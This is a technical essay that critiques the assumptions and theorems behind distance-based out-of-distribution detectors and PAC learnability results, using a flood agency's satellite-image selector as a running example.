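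For their main guarantee, Morteza and Li drop the flat density and assume that the OOD embeddings are Gaussian with the same covariance as the ID classes. This changes which score is best. In a one-dimensional example, let the single ID class have mean 0 and the OOD embeddings have mean 3, both with variance 1. The likelihood ratio of OOD to ID is then $\exp(3z-4.5)$, which increases with $z$. It is about 4.5 at $z=2$ and less than one in ten million at $z=-4$. The Mahalanobis distance would nevertheless flag $z=-4$ first, because it is twice as far from the ID mean.

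The guarantee is also limited to the difference between the average scores of ID and OOD inputs, before taking the logarithm, so it does not bound an error rate. In 512 dimensions, the term for an ID input's own class averages $2^{-256}$, so the difference is practically zero even when the ID and OOD clouds are far enough apart for a detector to separate them perfectly. The paper's simulations are more informative about errors because they measured the missed-OOD rate directly. That rate fell as the clouds moved apart and rose with the number of dimensions and classes.

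The agency's own formula, the distance to the nearest centroid divided by the cluster's spread, does not require a shared covariance. It has a different gap. If cluster $c$ is a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the density near it is proportional to

$$\sigma_c^{-d}\,\exp\!\big(-\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2/2\sigma_c^2\big)$$

Dividing the distance by the cluster's spread accounts for the exponential in the density but ignores the factor in front, which makes tight clusters denser. In two dimensions, if two clusters have the same number of points but spreads of 1 and 3, a point near the tight cluster has nine times the ID density of a point with the same score near the loose one. In 512 dimensions, a 10% difference in spread gives a factor of more than $10^{21}$, although the factor is smaller if the embeddings vary in only a few directions. The agency's score is the best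 one only if OOD inputs are more common around tight clusters by that same factor, which the agency probably didn't consider when it chose the formula.

### The nearest-neighbour theorem

The nearest-neighbour distance avoids the Gaussian assumption by estimating the ID density from the reference data. In *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, a thesis from 2023, the proof starts from the embeddings that lie within a given distance of $z$ on the unit sphere. If the k-th nearest of $n$ reference embeddings is at distance $r_k(z)$, and the embeddings have $m$ dimensions, the estimated density is

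$$\hat p_{\mathrm{ID}}(z)=\frac{k}{c_b\,n\,r_k(z)^{m-1}}$$

where $c_b$ is a geometric constant. A small distance means a high density.

The theorem of Sun and colleagues turns this estimate into a decision. They assume that a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs is OOD, and that the OOD density is a constant $c_0$ wherever the ID density is below a cut-off and zero everywhere else. Bayes' rule then gives the estimated probability that an input is ID:

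$$\hat p(\mathrm{ID}\mid z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat p_{\mathrm{ID}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat p_{\mathrm{ID}}(z)+\varepsilon\,\hat p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(z)}$$

The theorem shows that accepting inputs whose neighbour distance is below a threshold is the same as accepting those for which this probability is at least $\beta$.

The cut-off does most of the work. The theorem places it at

$$\hat p_{\mathrm{ID}}(z)=\frac{\beta\,\varepsilon\,c_0}{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

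which is exactly the density at which the probability would reach $\beta$. The estimated OOD density is therefore zero for every input that the selector accepts. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $c_0=1$, the cut-off is 0.111. An input just below it has an estimated probability of just under 0.5 of being ID, and for an input just above it the probability jumps to 1. A mudflow that resembles a muddy river lies in a dense part of the ID data, where the theorem assumes that no OOD input ever lies.

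Sun and colleagues choose the flat density because they have no strong prior information about OOD data, and they describe the theory as a complement to their experiments. The choice is a reasonable starting point, but the theorem equates two decision rules without bounding how often either is wrong. A developer also cannot read the estimated density as a real probability. In their largest experiment, the embeddings had 2,048 dimensions, so a 1% increase in distance would cut the estimate by a factor of about 700 million. The ranking of inputs is unaffected because the estimated density always falls as distance rises.

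Dropping the Gaussian assumption helped in that experiment, which used a model trained on 1,000 classes of object. The neighbour distance missed 38% of OOD images, compared with 63% for a Mahalanobis distance on embeddings from the same kind of training. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the large number of classes, which makes it less plausible that each class forms a Gaussian cloud.

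### A theorem that assumes the separation

Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, present an image classifier with what they call an "OOD separation guarantee". VOLTA scales every embedding to length one and learns a prototype $p_c$ for each class, also of length one. The cosine $z^\top p_c$ is 1 if the embedding and the prototype point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The uncertainty score is

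$$U(x)=1-\max_c\frac{\exp(z^\top p_c/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(z^\top p_j/\tau)}$$

with $\tau$ set to 0.1. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each prototype points in the average direction of its class.
- All but a small share of ID embeddings lie close to their own prototype.
- No OOD embedding has a cosine above $1-\Delta$ with any prototype.

The conclusion is that OOD inputs get higher average uncertainty, and that AUROC approaches 1 as $\Delta$ approaches 1 and the share of stray ID embeddings approaches zero.

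The third assumption already contains most of this conclusion. If ID embeddings have a cosine above $1-\Delta$ with their prototype and OOD embeddings never do, a threshold on the cosine separates them, so no theorem is needed. Ray and Srivastava remark that OOD inputs "naturally fall far from all prototypes", but a developer would have to demonstrate this for mudflows.

The conclusion also does not follow for VOLTA's own score, which depends on how far the best cosine is ahead of the others, because the assumptions restrict only the best one. For example, if the prototypes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and every ID embedding lies exactly on one of them, an ID input has cosines of 1 and 0, a lead of 1. An OOD input at (0.8, −0.6) has cosines of 0.8 and −0.6, which satisfies the assumption with $\Delta=0.2$, but its lead is 1.4, so its uncertainty is about 55 times lower than that of an ID input.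 Even with $\Delta=1$, an OOD input at (0, −1) has cosines of 0 and −1, so it gets the same uncertainty as the ID inputs, and the AUROC is 0.5.

A second theorem in the paper would matter even more to the planners, but it is false. It states that every wrong prediction has an uncertainty of at least $1-1/(1+e^{g/\tau})$, where $g$ is the lead of the wrong class over the right one, so a strict enough threshold would let no errors through. With two classes, however, the uncertainty never exceeds one half, while this bound always does. The proof contains a sign error, and the correct bound is $1/(1+e^{g/\tau})$, which approaches zero as the model becomes more confident in its mistake.

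The measured results are far from the theorem's limit. A VOLTA model trained on ten object classes reached an AUROC of 0.80 on OOD images from a dataset with 100 other classes. When the OOD images came from held-out classes of the same dataset, the AUROC was 0.57, little better than chance.

### NCDD, from endoscopy to satellite images

The Nearest Centroid Distance Deficit (NCDD) shows what can happen when a score is used in a new setting where its assumptions don't hold. Pokhrel and colleagues devised it for endoscopy. On one of their two datasets, they trained a network to recognise three healthy landmarks of the gut (the Z-line, pylorus and cecum) and used images of diseases and of polyps being removed as OOD data. Training pulls each labelled class together and pushes the classes apart, so they expected a healthy image to lie near one centroid and a diseased one to lie about equally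 far from all three. They therefore treated a low NCDD as a sign that an image was OOD.

They multiplied the two parts of the difference between the distances by weights that depend on the size of the embedding. They tuned these weights on synthetic OOD images, which they made by filling a rectangle in healthy images with random values and adding noise.

The averages reported by Pokhrel and colleagues only partly support the expectation. For OOD images, the mean distance to the nearest centroid was 0.64, and the other two distances added up to 5.36, or an average of 2.68 each. The average diseased image was about four times closer to one centroid than to the others. For healthy images the factor was about 18. Much of this contrast is already present in the nearest distance alone. In that 2024 test, it missed 33.5% of OOD images, compared with 32.4% for the plain difference and 30.9% for the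 weighted one. Pokhrel and colleagues also report that esophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet, closely resembles a healthy Z-line in the embedding space, which conflicts with the formula's assumption about where diseased images lie.

Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues then applied NCDD to satellite images. They replaced the labelled classes with k-means clusters of the pretraining embeddings, which require no labels. The first version of *SHRUG-FM* gave the two parts fixed weights of 1 and 14, where 14 is the number of clusters minus one. The later version uses 64 clusters, gives the nearest distance a weight of 63, and divides each distance by the cluster's spread.

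This change removes the original reason for the score. Training pushes labelled classes apart, but k-means divides even a continuous cloud of embeddings into clusters, so ordinary images can easily lie on the border between two of them. I also see no obvious reason why an unfamiliar landscape would be equally far from 64 arbitrary centres. By the method for finding hidden assumptions, NCDD is the best score only if the ratio of OOD to ID inputs is highest in the spaces between the clusters.

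NCDD can mislead when a point lies outside the range of the centroids. Suppose three centroids lie on a line at 0, 4 and 8. A point at 0 has distances 0, 4 and 8, so its NCDD is $(4+8)-2\times0=12$. A point at −100 has distances 100, 104 and 108, so its NCDD is also $(104+108)-2\times100=12$. Dividing the distances by cluster spreads of 2, 1 and 1 leaves the first score at 12 but raises the second to $(104+108)-2\times50=112$. Since a high NCDD counts as familiar, the farther point now looks safer.

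| Point | NCDD, plain distances | NCDD, distances ÷ spread | Nearest distance ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 1 |
| −100 | 12 | 112 | 50 |

With plain distances, a point's distance to another centroid can exceed its distance to the nearest one by at most the distance between those two centroids. The difference reaches this maximum at the centroid at 0 and at every point to its left. Dividing the distances by the spreads removes the limit. Moving one unit to the left then adds half a unit to the nearest distance and one unit to each of the other two, so the score rises by one.

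If the spreads are 1, 2 and 2 instead, the result depends on whether the developer picks the nearest cluster before or after dividing by the spreads. The point at −100 scores −94 if before and 50 if after, while the point at 0 scores 6 either way. Two programmers could therefore implement the same formula and build selectors that make opposite decisions about the same image.

Giving every embedding the same length limits the problem. If that length is one, no two embeddings are more than 2 apart, and a point at −100 cannot occur. But the ranking can still be wrong. If centroids lie at 0°, 40° and 80° on a circle of radius one, an ordinary image at 20°, on the border between two clusters, has an NCDD of 0.65. An outlier at −60° is three times as far in degrees from its nearest centroid, but its NCDD is 1.41, so the selector flags the border image first.

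*SHRUG-FM* pairs NCDD with a safeguard, the distance to the nearest centroid divided by that cluster's spread. In the example, this scaled distance is 50 for the far point, which clearly marks it as unfamiliar. The safeguard works only if the final selector, a decision tree, uses it. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues let an automatic procedure choose the tree's input signals for each task. If the labelled images contain no very distant inputs, keeping the signal that would catch them offers little measurable benefit, so the procedure may drop it.

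The two versions of *SHRUG-FM* also interpret NCDD differently. The first version's text treats a high NCDD as a sign of an OOD input, but its results table ranks images by minus NCDD, so low values count as suspicious. The later version consistently treats a low NCDD as a sign of failure, as the endoscopy paper did. A decision tree can learn the right direction from labelled failures, but an engineer who set a threshold by hand from the first version's text would flag the most typical images and accept those between clusters.

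### Distance depends on the coordinates

All these formulas measure distance in the coordinates the encoder produces, and those coordinates are partly arbitrary. For example, the point (3, 0) is farther from the origin than (0, 2), but doubling the second coordinate of every point turns (0, 2) into (0, 4), which is farther than (3, 0).

Such a change need not affect the model's predictions. If the agency doubles one coordinate of every embedding and halves the next layer's weights on that coordinate, every flood map stays the same. But the centroid and nearest-neighbour distances change, and so does the list of maps that go to the analyst. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that the distances are meaningful. The Mahalanobis distance stays the same under this or any other reversible linear change of coordinates, because the covariance matrix changes too and cancels the effect.

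In an early result, Sun and colleagues reduced the missed-OOD rate of their neighbour distance by 61 percentage points by scaling all embeddings to length one. ID embeddings tended to be longer than OOD ones, so without the scaling, two ID images could be far apart just because their embeddings were long.

Even perfect knowledge of the ID density does not solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, consider a user with the true density and unlimited data. They argue that whether an input is an outlier should not depend on the coordinates used to describe it. If the outliers are the points more than one unit from the origin, they are still the outliers after a switch from ordinary coordinates to a radius and angles. But density does depend on the coordinates, because stretching part of a space lowers the density there.

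Suppose each image has a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1, with ID density $2x$. An image at $x=0.9$ has density 1.8 and one at $x=0.3$ has density 0.6, so the second looks more unusual. If we store $y=x^4$ instead, we lose no information, but the density becomes $2x/(4x^3)=1/(2x^2)$. This is about 0.6 for the first image and 5.6 for the second, so the first now looks more unusual.

The likelihood ratio does not change, because both of its densities are divided by the same $4x^3$, so the fault lies in the flat OOD density. A density that is flat in $x$ is steeply sloped in $y$, so a developer who calls it neutral is favouring one coordinate system over all the others. In an embedding space, training determines that system for reasons unrelated to OOD inputs.

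### When training discards the difference

A reversible change of coordinates keeps all the information, but training an encoder often loses some. In feature collapse, the encoder discards the differences that mark an input as unfamiliar. If a mudflow and a muddy river get the same embedding, no score computed from that embedding can separate them. Some training methods are designed to preserve distances for this reason.

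Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) study a common form of this problem in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, which they call domain-sensitivity collapse. It arises when all training images come from one domain, such as a single type of microscope slide or satellite sensor. Features that distinguish this domain from others are the same for every class, so they do not help the model tell the classes apart. The training objective does not reward keeping these features, and common techniques such as weight decay, which shrinks unneeded weights, push the network to drop them. The remaining features lie mostly in a small subspace that separates the classes.

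The effective rank measures the collapse. It is roughly the number of directions in which the embeddings vary, and it equals $r$ if the variance is spread evenly over $r$ directions. The network has 2,048 dimensions, but on six of eight single-domain datasets the effective rank was close to the number of classes. On EuroSAT, which contains satellite images, it was about 8. The two exceptions were datasets of rock and rubbish photographs, whose classes are so varied that the network had to keep more detail.

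Their main theorem concerns a distance score when both ID and OOD embeddings lie almost entirely within the class subspace. Let $\tau^2$ now bound the average squared length of the part outside the subspace, and let $\varepsilon$ be the remaining difference between ID and OOD embeddings inside it. The score distributions of ID and OOD inputs then satisfy

$$W_1\le\varepsilon+4\tau^2$$

where $W_1$ is the average amount by which one would have to move the scores of one group to get those of the other. The second term comes from a lemma on squared distances. For ordinary distances it becomes $2\tau$, which is larger when $\tau$ is small.

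This theorem's assumptions need the same scrutiny as VOLTA's. It assumes that OOD embeddings resemble ID embeddings inside the subspace and have only a small component outside it, which almost directly implies similar scores. A small $W_1$ also does not imply a poor AUROC. If all ID scores lie between 0.010 and 0.011 and all OOD scores between 0.012 and 0.013, $W_1$ is only about 0.002, but the AUROC is 1. Yang and colleagues found that OOD embeddings had a larger component outside the subspace than ID embeddings in 28 of 30 runs on the six collapsed datasets. They present their bounds as a diagnosis of why scores fail and do not claim that every possible score must fail.

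The Mahalanobis distance can amplify this faint signal because it gives more weight to directions in which ID data barely vary. If the ID variance in some direction is 0.0001 and an OOD input deviates by 0.1, the squared distance grows by $0.1^2/0.0001=100$. But engineers often add a constant to every variance to keep the calculation stable, and with a constant of 1, the same deviation adds only about 0.01. The size of this constant, which few reports mention, can therefore determine whether the selector detects the OOD input.

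Experimental evidence adds to the theorem's support for the claim that collapse causes the failures. When Yang and colleagues trained the network to also learn domain features from DINOv2, a foundation model trained on varied images, the effective rank rose in 39 of 40 runs. With 95% of ID images accepted, the missed-OOD rate on images from other domains fell by about 12 percentage points for the Mahalanobis distance and 13 for the nearest-neighbour distance.

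Starting from a foundation model does not by itself prevent the collapse. When DINOv2 itself was fine-tuned on data from one domain, its effective rank declined and its missed-OOD rate rose overall. Adapting the encoder to flood images may therefore improve the maps but make the warning signal worse.

Leaving the encoder unchanged has a different weakness. The frozen DINOv2 missed only 1.09% of images from other domains, but 81.21% of images that showed an unseen class from the same domain. Such an encoder would probably catch a chest X-ray uploaded to the flood system by mistake, but it would be more likely to miss the mudflow, which is an unseen class in an ordinary satellite image.

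## What cannot be learned from familiar data alone

Each distance formula uses only in-distribution (ID) data and relies on an assumption about where out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs lie. Several theorems show that neither more ID data nor a cleverer formula can remove the need for this assumption. They also show which assumptions would be enough, so a reviewer can use the theorems to identify what a justification is missing.

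### What it means to learn something

Computer scientists usually ask whether a problem is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable, a notion Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Suppose the flood agency wants to know how deep water can be before its trucks stall, and it sets the limit at the deepest crossing in a list of independent, successful ones. Under this rule, no truck enters water that is too deep, but passable crossings deeper than any on the list are forbidden. The chance that $n$ listed crossings all miss the deepest 5% of passable ones is $0.95^n$, which falls below 1% at $n=90$. With 90 crossings, the agency therefore has at least a 99% chance that its rule forbids at most 5% of passable crossings. "Probably" refers to the 99% and "approximately" to the 5%.

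In general, a learner is a procedure that turns data into a rule. Write $R(h)$ for the risk of rule $h$, meaning its average error, and $\hat h$ for the rule that the learner picks. A problem is PAC-learnable if one learner can satisfy

$$P\Big(R(\hat h)\le\inf_h R(h)+\varepsilon\Big)\ge1-\delta$$

for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, given enough examples, in every situation that the problem allows. Here $\inf_h R(h)$ is the risk of the best available rule.

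The truck rule works for any truck and any set of rivers. It needs no examples of stalled trucks, because the agency knows that trucks stall only when the water is too deep. But nobody knows in advance in which direction unfamiliar flood images will differ from familiar ones.

### Two worlds with the same familiar data

A small example shows why this lack of knowledge matters. Suppose each image has one feature, the brightness of the water, and ID images are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The selector must accept 95% of them. In the dark world, the OOD inputs are oil spills, spread evenly over [0, 0.05]. In the bright world, they are volcanic mudflows, spread evenly over [0.95, 1].

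Each world has a perfect rule. In the dark world, the selector flags everything up to 0.05, which catches every oil spill and produces exactly the permitted 5% of false alarms. In the bright world, it flags everything from 0.95 up.

A learner that gets only ID data cannot tell which world it is in, because the ID data are the same in both, so it must choose its rule in the same way in both. Let $F_{\text{dark}}$ and $F_{\text{bright}}$ be the lengths that the rule flags inside the two OOD intervals. The intervals do not overlap, so the two lengths add up to at most 0.05. The missed-OOD rates then satisfy

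$$\Big(1-\frac{F_{\text{dark}}}{0.05}\Big)+\Big(1-\frac{F_{\text{bright}}}{0.05}\Big)\ge1$$

At least one of the two rates is therefore 50% or more. The argument does not depend on the sample size, so more ID images would not help. Choosing the rule at random would not help either, because the inequality also holds for average rates.

A distance score does as well as any learner can in these two worlds. The average ID brightness is 0.5, so a selector based on distance from the average flags inputs in [0, 0.025] and [0.975, 1]. It misses half the OOD inputs in each world. But if the OOD inputs lie between 0.475 and 0.525, it misses all of them.

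Cutting the range into 20 equal intervals gives 20 possible worlds, each with its own perfect rule. Any rule the learner chooses has a missed-OOD rate that averages at least 95% over these worlds, which is no better than flagging 5% of images at random. *GradPCA* (2025) gives a more general theorem that, for any detector and any fixed ID distribution, some OOD distribution makes the detector no better than random guessing. Moving ID inputs within the accepted region and within the flagged region, without changing how many fall in each, produces such a distribution.

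### When no learner can succeed

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study OOD detection over classes of paired ID and OOD distributions. They require that, for every pair in the class, the learner's expected risk approach that of the best available rule as the number of ID examples grows.

If the class contains every possible pair, no learner can do this unless all its available rules flag the same inputs. The difficulty comes from overlap, as when some mudflows and some muddy rivers have the same embedding. Accepting every image with that embedding causes the fewest mistakes if one in ten is a mudflow, but flagging them all is better if nine in ten are. The ID data contain no information about this proportion, so the learner cannot know which decision is better.

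Removing the overlap is not enough. The support of a distribution is the region where its inputs can occur. Even if the ID and OOD supports never overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that learning is impossible under three conditions:

- For every possible input, at least one available rule flags it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept.
- The available rules have a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the measure of flexibility used in generalisation bounds.

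For standard neural networks and separate supports, Fang and colleagues show that learning is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A finite dimension, which normally makes ordinary classification learnable, is not enough here. Digital images are finite in number, but there are about $10^{9864}$ possible greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades, so this finiteness is of no practical use.

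Similar theorems hold for AUROC, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by reporting a measure that has no threshold.

Fang and colleagues find a condition, which they call compatibility, that is necessary and sufficient for OOD detection to be learnable when the input space is bounded and the number of possible ID distributions is limited. For each ID distribution, a single rule must be nearly the best available both on the ID data and against every OOD distribution that could accompany it. The dark and bright worlds violate this condition because no rule is good in both, even though each has a perfect rule. A reviewer can apply the test informally by asking whether one selector could handle every kind of OOD input the developer has promised to catch.

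The nearest-neighbour distance score of Sun and colleagues approaches the best possible risk if a minimum gap separates the ID and OOD supports, the inputs lie in a closed and bounded region, and the ID classes are themselves learnable. Fang and colleagues call this case far-OOD detection. They describe it as an open question whether detection is feasible when OOD inputs resemble ID inputs.

### Which assumptions are enough

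Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examine whether OOD detection is uniformly or non-uniformly learnable under a series of assumptions. Under uniform learnability, the same number of examples is enough for every distribution in the class, so a user can calculate it in advance. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner always needs only finitely many examples, but the number depends on the unknown distribution. If the width of the in-distribution (ID) support has a known limit, the non-uniform results become uniform, except in the last row.

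| Assumption | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Separate supports only | no | no |
| Gap of more than $\tau$ between supports | yes | if the ID support is bounded |
| Separate supports, smooth ID or OOD density | yes | if the ID support is bounded |
| Separate supports, convex ID support, two or more dimensions | no | no |
| The same, and the ID data have a density | yes | no, even if bounded |

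Let $\pi$ be the fraction of incoming inputs that are OOD, and count each false alarm and each missed OOD input as one mistake. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that for every learner, there is a pair of distributions with separate supports on which its expected risk is at least $\pi(1-\pi)$.

Suppose the ID images are spread evenly over [0, 1], except that there might be a tiny hole with all the OOD inputs at a single point inside it. If the hole would take up a billionth of the range, then when there is no hole, the chance that any of a million images lands in that spot is at most 0.1%, so the learner can hardly tell whether the hole exists. Let $a$ be the highest chance that the learned rule accepts any single point. If there is a hole and the OOD inputs are at the point where this chance is highest, the risk is at least about $\pi a$. If there is no hole, the rule accepts each ID input with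 a chance of at most $a$, so the risk is at least $(1-\pi)(1-a)$. Lowering one bound raises the other, and the larger of the two is smallest at $a=1-\pi$, where both equal $\pi(1-\pi)$.

If 10% of inputs are OOD, no learner can guarantee a risk below 9%, and accepting every image without looking at it already gives a risk of 10%. The same argument disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that compatibility would be sufficient whenever the available rules are simple enough for ordinary classification.

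Now suppose every OOD input is more than $\tau$ away from every possible ID input. The learner can accept an image if its nearest reference image is at most $\tau$ away, and flag it otherwise. This rule uses the nearest-neighbour distance with $k=1$ and a threshold of $\tau$. It misses no OOD inputs, however few reference images there are, but with too few it flags many ID images.

How many in-distribution (ID) examples are enough depends on how widely the ID data are spread. Suppose the embedding space contains 3,000 small islands, all more than $\tau$ apart. The ID data are spread equally over 2,000 islands chosen at random, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) data over the other 1,000. After 1,000 ID examples, the learner has seen at most 1,000 of the ID islands, and it cannot tell the remaining ID islands from the OOD ones. If it accepts inputs from unseen islands, it accepts every OOD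 input. If it flags them, it rejects at least half of the ID inputs. For any fixed number of examples, the same problem arises if there are enough islands.

Bounding the ID support removes this problem because only so many islands fit into a limited space. If no two ID embeddings are more than $R$ apart and each has $n$ dimensions, Garov and Chaudhuri cover the space with at most $M$ cubes, each so small that all its points are within $\tau$ of each other:

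$$M<\Big(\frac{2\sqrt n\,R}{\tau}\Big)^n$$

Once the reference images include one from every cube that holds a noticeable share of the ID data, the selector raises few false alarms. Their argument shows that this many reference images are enough (they print the case $\delta=\varepsilon$):

$$N=\frac{M}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

For embeddings of length one, $R=2$. With a generous gap of $\tau=1$, $\varepsilon$ at 5% and $\delta$ at 1%, the formulas give:

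| Dimensions | Cubes | Reference images that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | about 5,200 |
| 8 | 268 million | about 130 billion |
| 512 | about $10^{1002}$ | more than $10^{1006}$ |

These are worst-case figures, and far fewer examples are enough when the data fill only a small part of the space. But the figures show that even a uniform guarantee may be useless to an agency with 10,000 stored images. A non-uniform guarantee is even less useful for planning, because it establishes only that some finite number would be enough.

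With a fixed dataset, the agency can learn more from a direct test. It sets the threshold at $\tau$ and runs the selector on held-out ID images. If 299 independent images all pass, the zero-failure calculation puts the false-alarm rate below 1% with 95% confidence, without any formula for $N$. If many fail, the agency needs more reference images. However, the agency cannot use ID data to test whether the gap is as wide as $\tau$, and the guarantee of missing no OOD inputs depends entirely on that. The agency also has to establish $\tau$ again after every encoder update.

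**Smooth densities.** A density is Hölder continuous if it cannot change too abruptly between nearby points:

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le C\,\lVert x-y\rVert^{\gamma}$$

If the OOD density is smooth in this sense and the supports are separate, OOD inputs must be rare close to ID data. The OOD density is zero at any ID point, so in one dimension with $C=2$ and $\gamma=1$, it is at most $2r$ at a distance $r$ from that point, and at most 2% of OOD inputs lie within 0.1 of it. A learner can therefore accept small neighbourhoods around its reference images. If the ID density is smooth instead, the learner accepts only regions where ID images are plentiful and rejects the sparse edges.

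Either way, the developer must know $C$ and $\gamma$ beforehand. This is hard for the OOD density, because it requires knowing how inputs that nobody has collected are distributed. For example, a broken sensor that sends thousands of nearly identical images would violate a smoothness assumption with any modest $C$, since almost all the OOD data would lie near one point.

**Convex support.** A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the ID support is convex, it contains the convex hull of the reference images, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all, so the learner can safely accept everything in the hull. In one dimension, the hull is the interval from the lowest to the highest example, and accepting it works for the same reason as the truck rule.

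In two dimensions, using the convex hull of the ID examples to recognize new ID images can fail completely. Suppose the ID support is a disc, but almost all the data lie on its edge. The convex hull of 100 examples on the edge is a polygon that touches the circle only at those 100 points, so nearly every new ID image falls just outside it. The same happens with a million examples. Requiring the ID data to have a density rules out this case, because the edge then has zero probability. However, the data can still be concentrated arbitrarily close to the edge, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution.

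The convexity assumption is false for many distance scores because they scale embeddings to length one. This puts all embeddings on the surface of a sphere, so the midpoint between two different embeddings lies inside the sphere, where no embedding can be.

### The quantity that distance leaves out

The flood planners need a selector that stops bad maps of familiar scenes as well as unfamiliar ones. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) work out the best selector for this task. The user chooses $\rho$, the smallest share of ID inputs the selector must accept, and a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The best selector minimises $(1-w)$ times the selective risk on ID inputs plus $w$ times the missed-OOD rate.

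Write $r(x)$ for the conditional risk, which is the expected loss of the model's prediction on an ID input at $x$, and $g(x)=p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{ID}}(x)$ for the likelihood ratio. If the selector accepts a region $A$ that contains exactly the share $\rho$ of ID inputs, the quantity to minimise is

$$\int_A\Big[\frac{1-w}{\rho}\,r(x)+w\,g(x)\Big]\,p_{\mathrm{ID}}(x)\,dx$$

The selector has to fill the quota $\rho$ with ID inputs, so it should accept those for which the bracket is smallest. Multiplying the bracket by $\rho/(1-w)$ does not change the order and gives the ideal score:

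$$s(x)=r(x)+\frac{w\rho}{1-w}\,g(x)$$

Four invented images show what each part contributes. With $w=0.5$ and $\rho=0.95$, the likelihood ratio has a weight of 0.95.

| Image | $r(x)$ | $g(x)$ | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary river | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.145 |
| Desert flood | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.305 |
| Familiar river under cloud shadow | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.495 |
| Possible mudflow | 0.05 | 2.0 | 1.950 |

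Even a distance score that matched the likelihood ratio perfectly would rate the shadowed river as reliable as the ordinary one and more reliable than the desert flood. The ideal score ranks the desert flood above the shadowed river, because the model often fails under cloud shadows. A distance from the pretraining data cannot reflect these failures, because it does not depend on the flood model. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake and also derives a selector that adds a term for the model's risk to a term for the density ratio.

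In 2024, Franc and colleagues tested their formula on a classifier of everyday images with five OOD datasets. The sum beat both of its parts on every dataset. On one of the harder ones, its combined risk, averaged over all values of $\rho$, was 6.1%, compared with 14.1% for the likelihood ratio alone and 17.5% for the classifier's own confidence. But they had learned the likelihood ratio from examples of the same OOD dataset, so these results show how much a user could gain from examples that are rarely available in practice.

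A developer can estimate $r(x)$ from labelled ID data in the ordinary way, but cannot estimate $g(x)$ from ID data alone, because its numerator depends on OOD inputs. Franc and colleagues prove that if the learner can choose between at least two different selectors, the combined problem is not PAC-learnable from ID data over all possible distributions. They therefore estimate the ratio $g(x)$ from unlabelled deployment data.

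Their formula does not quite fit the flood agency's needs because it counts every accepted OOD input as a mistake, even though a good map of an unfamiliar desert flood is useful to the planners. To rank such maps correctly, the agency would also need the model's expected loss on OOD inputs, which cannot be learned from ID data either.

Language models face a similar obstacle. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a detector that must decide whether a model ever produces false statements. They prove that for most collections of possible truths, no detector can succeed if it learns only from correct statements. For example, if the true statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit, a detector that has seen 1 to 1,000 cannot determine whether 1,001 is an error. If the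 detector also learns from incorrect statements labelled as such, detection becomes possible for every countable collection, provided it can see as many examples as it needs.

### Why benchmarks look better than the theorems

Many published detectors do well in tests despite the impossibility theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and benchmarks may have helpful properties, and that tests measure something closer to the average case than the worst case. This explanation is reasonable because the theorems allow the OOD distribution to be chosen to defeat a known learner, and real mudflows don't arise that way. The theorems show that no learner succeeds everywhere, but one could still succeed on every input the agency will meet.

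If the reply is right that a gap between ID and OOD embeddings explains the detectors' success, they should do well when the gap is wide and badly when it closes. The frozen encoder DINOv2 showed this pattern, missing far more images of unseen classes from the same domain than images from other domains.

But success on a benchmark may also come from the way researchers use it. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, examined detectors that developers fit partly on OOD examples. The usual check is to test such a detector on other images from the same OOD dataset. Lee and Kang also tested each one on an OOD dataset that they had left out of the fitting entirely. Their widest linear detector, which used all the features of the classifier, gave these AUROC values, averaged over several networks:

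| Classifier trained on | Same OOD dataset | Left-out OOD dataset | Score with no fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

On ImageNet, only about a quarter of the apparent gain over the unfitted score remained. On CIFAR-100, fitting made the detector worse than a score that used no OOD data. The detectors had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. In the two-worlds example, a selector fitted on oil spills learns to flag the dark end, and testing it on more oil spills cannot show how it handles mudflows.

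Two of their results are more encouraging. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset produced no false gain, so a developer can safely choose one setting this way. The loss on left-out datasets also shrank as more OOD datasets were used for fitting, and was still shrinking at the largest number available. More varied examples may therefore help, though the experiment does not show how much.

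### What the justification has to state and check

The impossibility results apply mainly to a developer's claim to limit missed OOD inputs. A limit on false alarms concerns ID data, which the agency has. A limit on selective risk can be proved under exchangeability, but only on average over inputs, because no useful guarantee of this kind can hold for each input separately without further assumptions.

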